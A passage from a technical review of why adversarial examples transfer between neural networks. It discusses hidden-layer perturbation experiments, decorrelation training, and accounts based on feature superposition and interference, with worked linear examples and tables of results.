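To find how much of the effect survives, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths. Within an ℓ2 budget of ε, the perturbation that raises the first network's score most is εw/‖w‖, and it raises that score by ε‖w‖. The same perturbation raises the second network's score by εw·(Qw)/‖w‖. Dividing the second rise by the first gives the transfer ratio:

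w·(Qw)/‖w‖² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and Qw. The result is the gradient-alignment formula applied to a hidden layer. The two networks have identical input gradients, but their gradients with respect to the hidden layer differ by the angle θ.

For a random rotation, BenShmuel's calculation for random directions applies again: cos θ has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√H. It is roughly normally distributed when H is large, so its average absolute value is √(2/π) times its standard deviation:

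average of |cos θ| ≈ √(2/(πH))

With 512 dimensions, this is 0.035, so the perturbation typically has about 3.5% of its original effect. It is as likely to lower the second network's score as to raise it.

Gupta and colleagues write that the size of the harm falls exponentially with H, but their formula gives a much slower decline, in which quadrupling H only halves the expected size. The quantity that falls exponentially is the upper limit on the probability of substantial transfer:

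Pr(|cos θ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

Increasing H from 256 to 512 cuts this limit from about 1.2% to 0.007% for a ratio of at least 0.2. The ratio's expected size only falls from 0.050 to 0.035.

A unit-by-unit comparison of hidden layers therefore predicts transfer poorly, because two networks can look unrelated by that measure and still share every adversarial example. But this argument assumes that the two networks respond alike to perturbed images, which is what the other accounts try to explain. Models can agree on ordinary images and still respond differently to perturbed ones, as the linear and quadratic models trained with the XOR pixels showed.

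### Perturbing the hidden layers of ten networks

Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet18s that differed only in their random seeds. Each classified about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The researchers took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them all to a chosen class. They added it either to the images or to the output of layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, and optimised it against one, three, five or seven networks at once.

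Image perturbations succeeded about as often on the remaining networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Perturbations of the hidden layers could be just as effective on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others. Attacks on layer 1 occasionally transferred to some extent, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much at that depth. They found little or no transfer at layers 5, 7 and 9.

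Neither a larger budget nor a larger set of attacked networks improved transfer. This fits the random-rotation model, in which knowing how several networks arrange a layer doesn't help predict how another network will arrange it. But attacking several networks at once did improve transfer when Liu and colleagues perturbed the images themselves.

A ResNet18 differs from the mathematical model because most rotations of a hidden layer would change what its rectified linear units do. Reordering the channels is a more realistic example, since it leaves the function unchanged if the connected weights are reordered to match. Nothing makes training runs with different random seeds put the same edge detector in the same channel. A hidden-layer perturbation that targets the detector in one network would then reach an unrelated channel in the other.

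The failures may have causes other than different coordinates. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, and a hidden-layer attack may also exploit peculiarities of the networks it was optimised on. Researchers could test this by using ordinary images to fit a linear map from one network's hidden layer to the other's, then applying that map to the perturbation before adding it to the second network's hidden layer. If the attack then transferred, different coordinates would be the main cause of the failures.

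The perturbation budgets were also large. The smallest ℓ∞ limit was 0.25, about eight times the common 8/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Image perturbations transferred in this experiment, but that is weak evidence about whether faint ones do, which many other studies have measured.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Perturbations of internal representations transferred between fine-tuned versions of one model but mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that hidden-layer attacks also fail to transfer between ImageNet classifiers.

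An attack can use a hidden layer to choose a perturbation but add that perturbation to the image. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, 2019) reports that this improves targeted transfer, and infers that well-trained networks have similar abstract representations. The two results are compatible because the networks may represent similar things in different coordinates, and a perturbation of the image does not depend on those coordinates.

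### Training networks to have different features

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, give more direct evidence that separately trained networks differ mainly in their coordinates. They trained pairs of MNIST networks with the same architecture and varied the distance between each pair's weights. That distance did not correlate with transfer. At every distance, the two networks' features in a late hidden layer were strongly linearly correlated, on both ordinary and adversarial images. They conclude that an affine transformation (a linear map plus a constant shift) approximately converts one network's features into the other's.

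If the same perturbation fools both networks in the same way, their late features will probably move in related ways too, so the correlation on adversarial images is not independent evidence about the cause of transfer.

Wiedeman and Wang trained two networks side by side with an added penalty for correlation between their hidden features. Adversarial examples made with FGSM and PGD then transferred considerably less between the networks, which lost little accuracy on ordinary digits. The benefit shrank as the perturbation budget grew, perhaps because larger perturbations took the images outside the training distribution.

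Gupta and colleagues' argument implies that a change of coordinates alone could not have reduced the transfer of image perturbations, so the correlation penalty must have changed the functions that the networks compute. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that the penalty made the networks learn different non-robust features. To support this, they combined it with DVERGE, a method that trains networks to depend on different non-robust features. After DVERGE training, pairs that had started with the penalty shared fewer adversarial examples than pairs that had not.

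This result shows that two accurate networks need not have strongly correlated features, and that weakening the correlation can reduce transfer. It doesn't establish that a change in non-robust features was responsible, because forcing the hidden features apart may also have changed the networks' input gradients or moved their decision boundaries. The transfer test also used only MNIST.

### Features that share dimensions

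If rotating a representation makes no difference to input perturbations, the property that matters must be one that rotation preserves. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that this property is the set of angles between features.

In superposition, a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. An ImageNet ResNet-18, for example, has 1,000 classes but only 512 dimensions in the layer from which it computes their scores. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length one. A network that measures feature j by taking the dot product of vⱼ with the layer's activation h gets:

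vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over the other features i

The sum is interference, which is usually small because most features are absent from any one image. But an attacker can activate many features at once. If 50 other features each have an overlap of 0.2 with feature j, activating each by 0.1 makes feature j appear stronger by 1.0. Small pixel changes add up in a similar way in the linear account.

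Stevinson and colleagues work out the best attack for a simple linear network. A matrix Wₑ compresses the input into the hidden layer, and each class c has a direction w_c that the network uses to compute its score. An input perturbation r changes the score of class k relative to class j by:

(w_k − w_j)·(Wₑr) = r·Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Among perturbations r of a fixed ℓ2 length, the one that most raises class k's score relative to class j's points along Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j). If each class c has one input, whose direction in the hidden layer is also w_c, the best change to that input is proportional to w_c·(w_k − w_j). Changing a third class's input can therefore help change the model's prediction from j to k.

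One example has three classes in two dimensions. The last column shows the best change to the three inputs, before scaling, for turning class 1 into class 2.

| Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Best change to inputs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | −1, +1, 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) | −1, +1, −1.41 |

In network B, evidence for class 3 also counts for class 1 and against class 2, so lowering input 3 shifts the output towards class 2. In network A, class 3 overlaps equally with the other two classes, so the same change doesn't affect the choice between classes 1 and 2. The best perturbation for network A and the best for network B have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so each has 71% of the effect on the other network that the best perturbation of the same length would have.

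Rotating all the directions in one network leaves its best perturbation unchanged. If Q is the rotation, then QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and:

(QWₑ)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

In this linear model the rotated network computes the same function as the original, so the result is a special case of Gupta and colleagues' argument about inputs. No rotation can turn network A into network B, because the angle between classes 2 and 3 is 45 degrees in A and 135 degrees in B. Superposition adds a possible reason for separately trained networks to have the same angles.

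### How correlations in the data affect transfer

Stevinson and colleagues propose that a network arranges features to limit interference between those that often occur together. If no features tend to occur together, many arrangements work equally well, and the random seed determines which one the network learns. Strong correlations leave fewer good arrangements, so different seeds should produce similar angles between features.

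The experiment used a synthetic task in which each class has its own inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network has to compress these inputs into fewer dimensions than there are classes before it computes the class scores. Because the labelling rule is known, the correct label could be recomputed after each attack, and the experiment counted only perturbations that left it unchanged.

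The networks were trained on three kinds of data. In the uncorrelated data, the inputs were independent. In the paired data, each input was active together with a partner from another class. In the globally correlated data, the classes formed a circle and neighbours tended to be active together. The table compares networks trained from different random seeds. Geometric similarity is the correlation between the cosines of the angles in one network and those in the other.

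| Training data | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer rate (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% ± 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% ± 18% |
| Globally correlated | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% ± 11% |

The 5% figure is a problem for the linear account of transfer, which predicts that linear classifiers learn roughly the same weights from similar data. These networks were exactly linear and more than 95% accurate, yet they shared almost none. The narrow hidden layer let them reach similar accuracy with different weights.

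The rise to 98% is harder to attribute to superposition alone, because the feature account could predict more transfer too. Correlations also make one class's inputs informative about which other classes are likely to be active, so separately trained networks would have more predictive patterns in common.

Other tests on the synthetic task support the claim that superposition can cause vulnerability. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, so the number of classes alone cannot explain the difference.

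Stevinson and colleagues also report that PGD's perturbations closely matched the predicted ones, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence, because any gradient attack on a linear network follows directions of this form, whether or not the network's features overlap.

### What carries over to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers. They then measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

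Networks trained from different seeds had similar overlaps, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 depending on layer width. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar directions. The main text presents this consistency as support for the account but reports no transfer rates between the image classifiers, so the 5%, 33% and 98% figures apply only to the synthetic task. Similar overlaps would also be unsurprising under the feature account, since cats and dogs share many visible patterns.

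In the same experiments, removing most of the overlap between classes at the last layer did not make the networks much more robust, which is a difficulty for the account. As the narrow layer widened from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and accuracy on ordinary images rose from about 58% to 89%. Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 hardly changed, from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues cite this as evidence that vulnerability is not just a result of reduced capacity. Overlaps in earlier layers could explain the remaining vulnerability, though the main experiments did not measure them.

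The shared geometry also disappeared when a transformer trained on millions of other images was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between seeds. The paper suggests that a network with almost perfect accuracy no longer confuses particular pairs of classes, so nothing in the data favours one order over another.

If the geometry of the last layer determines transfer, these fine-tuned networks should share fewer adversarial examples than networks trained from scratch. Measuring this would be a useful test. However, the fine-tuned networks start from the same weights, which could make transfer more likely for other reasons.

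Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary, and they expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Some evidence from outside image classification suggests that interference can be similar across networks. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong et al. (2026) report that interventions based on interference patterns shared by two small language models also work on larger ones.

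### Changing superposition and changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the causal claim in both directions on small artificial networks. Each network compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then output a reconstruction of them. Networks use more superposition when features are rarer, so Gorton and Lewis varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. They measured vulnerability by how much a small perturbation could increase the reconstruction error.

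Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In the reverse test, adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference between features in the ordinary network was about twice that in the adversarially trained one. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others, which agrees with Stevinson and colleagues' emphasis on angles.

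Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they tested only how robustness affects superposition, using ResNet18s trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features chosen from a large learned set. Layers with more superposition should be harder to reconstruct. Reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks, so they infer that adversarial training reduced superposition.

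The feature account can also explain this result. If adversarial training makes a network stop using many fragile patterns, the network has fewer features to encode, and its activations should be easier to reconstruct. Superposition would then decrease even if it had not caused the original vulnerability.

Superposition may not always make networks more vulnerable. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training can increase the effective number of features while making a network more robust, depending on task difficulty and network capacity. It presents this as evidence against the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. A network could encode more features and still be harder to attack if the arrangement of features matters more than their number, but then the amount of superposition would be a poor predictor of robustness.

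Gorton and Lewis also counted the active features that the autoencoders found in adversarial images. In the last stage of the ResNet18, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. They interpret the increase as a sign that PGD exploits interference more effectively. But FGSM examples often transfer better than PGD examples when both are made on an ordinary surrogate. The extra features that PGD activates may therefore reflect interference specific to the attacked network, which would help little with transfer. Gorton and Lewis did not measure transfer in these experiments.

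### A rival account or a mechanism?

Superposition is easiest to read as a refinement of the linear account. Both explain how many small changes add up to a large one. Stevinson and colleagues argue that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while the overlaps between features determine which directions are harmful. Their results on synthetic networks show why linear models need not share those directions. On this view, linearity still explains why models are vulnerable, but it no longer explains why adversarial examples transfer between them.

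The relationship with the feature account is less clear. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to patterns in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues say that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how a network encodes it. In their uncorrelated task, evidence for class 3 is irrelevant to whether class 1 or class 2 has the larger total, yet it can change the network's choice between them. This is a defect in Nakkiran's sense, and it rarely transfers, which is consistent with the feature account.

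Superposition could also explain why ordinary perturbations transfer only in part. The best perturbations for networks A and B both lower the input for class 1 and raise the input for class 2, which is real evidence for the new label. The change to input 3 helps only in B. He and colleagues found a similar division when they separated the shared and specific parts of perturbations in trained image networks. Gorton and Lewis make a related argument about the mislabelled-data experiments, proposing that a new network can learn from adversarial examples because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that happen to interfere.

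On this reading, superposition turns statistics of the data into weaknesses that networks share. It rivals the feature account only if networks share interference that predicts nothing about the label. Researchers could test this on the correlated synthetic data by letting an attack change only inputs that belong to neither the original class nor the target, then training a new network on the altered examples with the target labels. If some perturbations transferred but did not help the new network learn the correct classes, that would support superposition as a separate cause. If the perturbations that transferred, and only those, also helped it learn, superposition would more likely be a way networks encode the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe.
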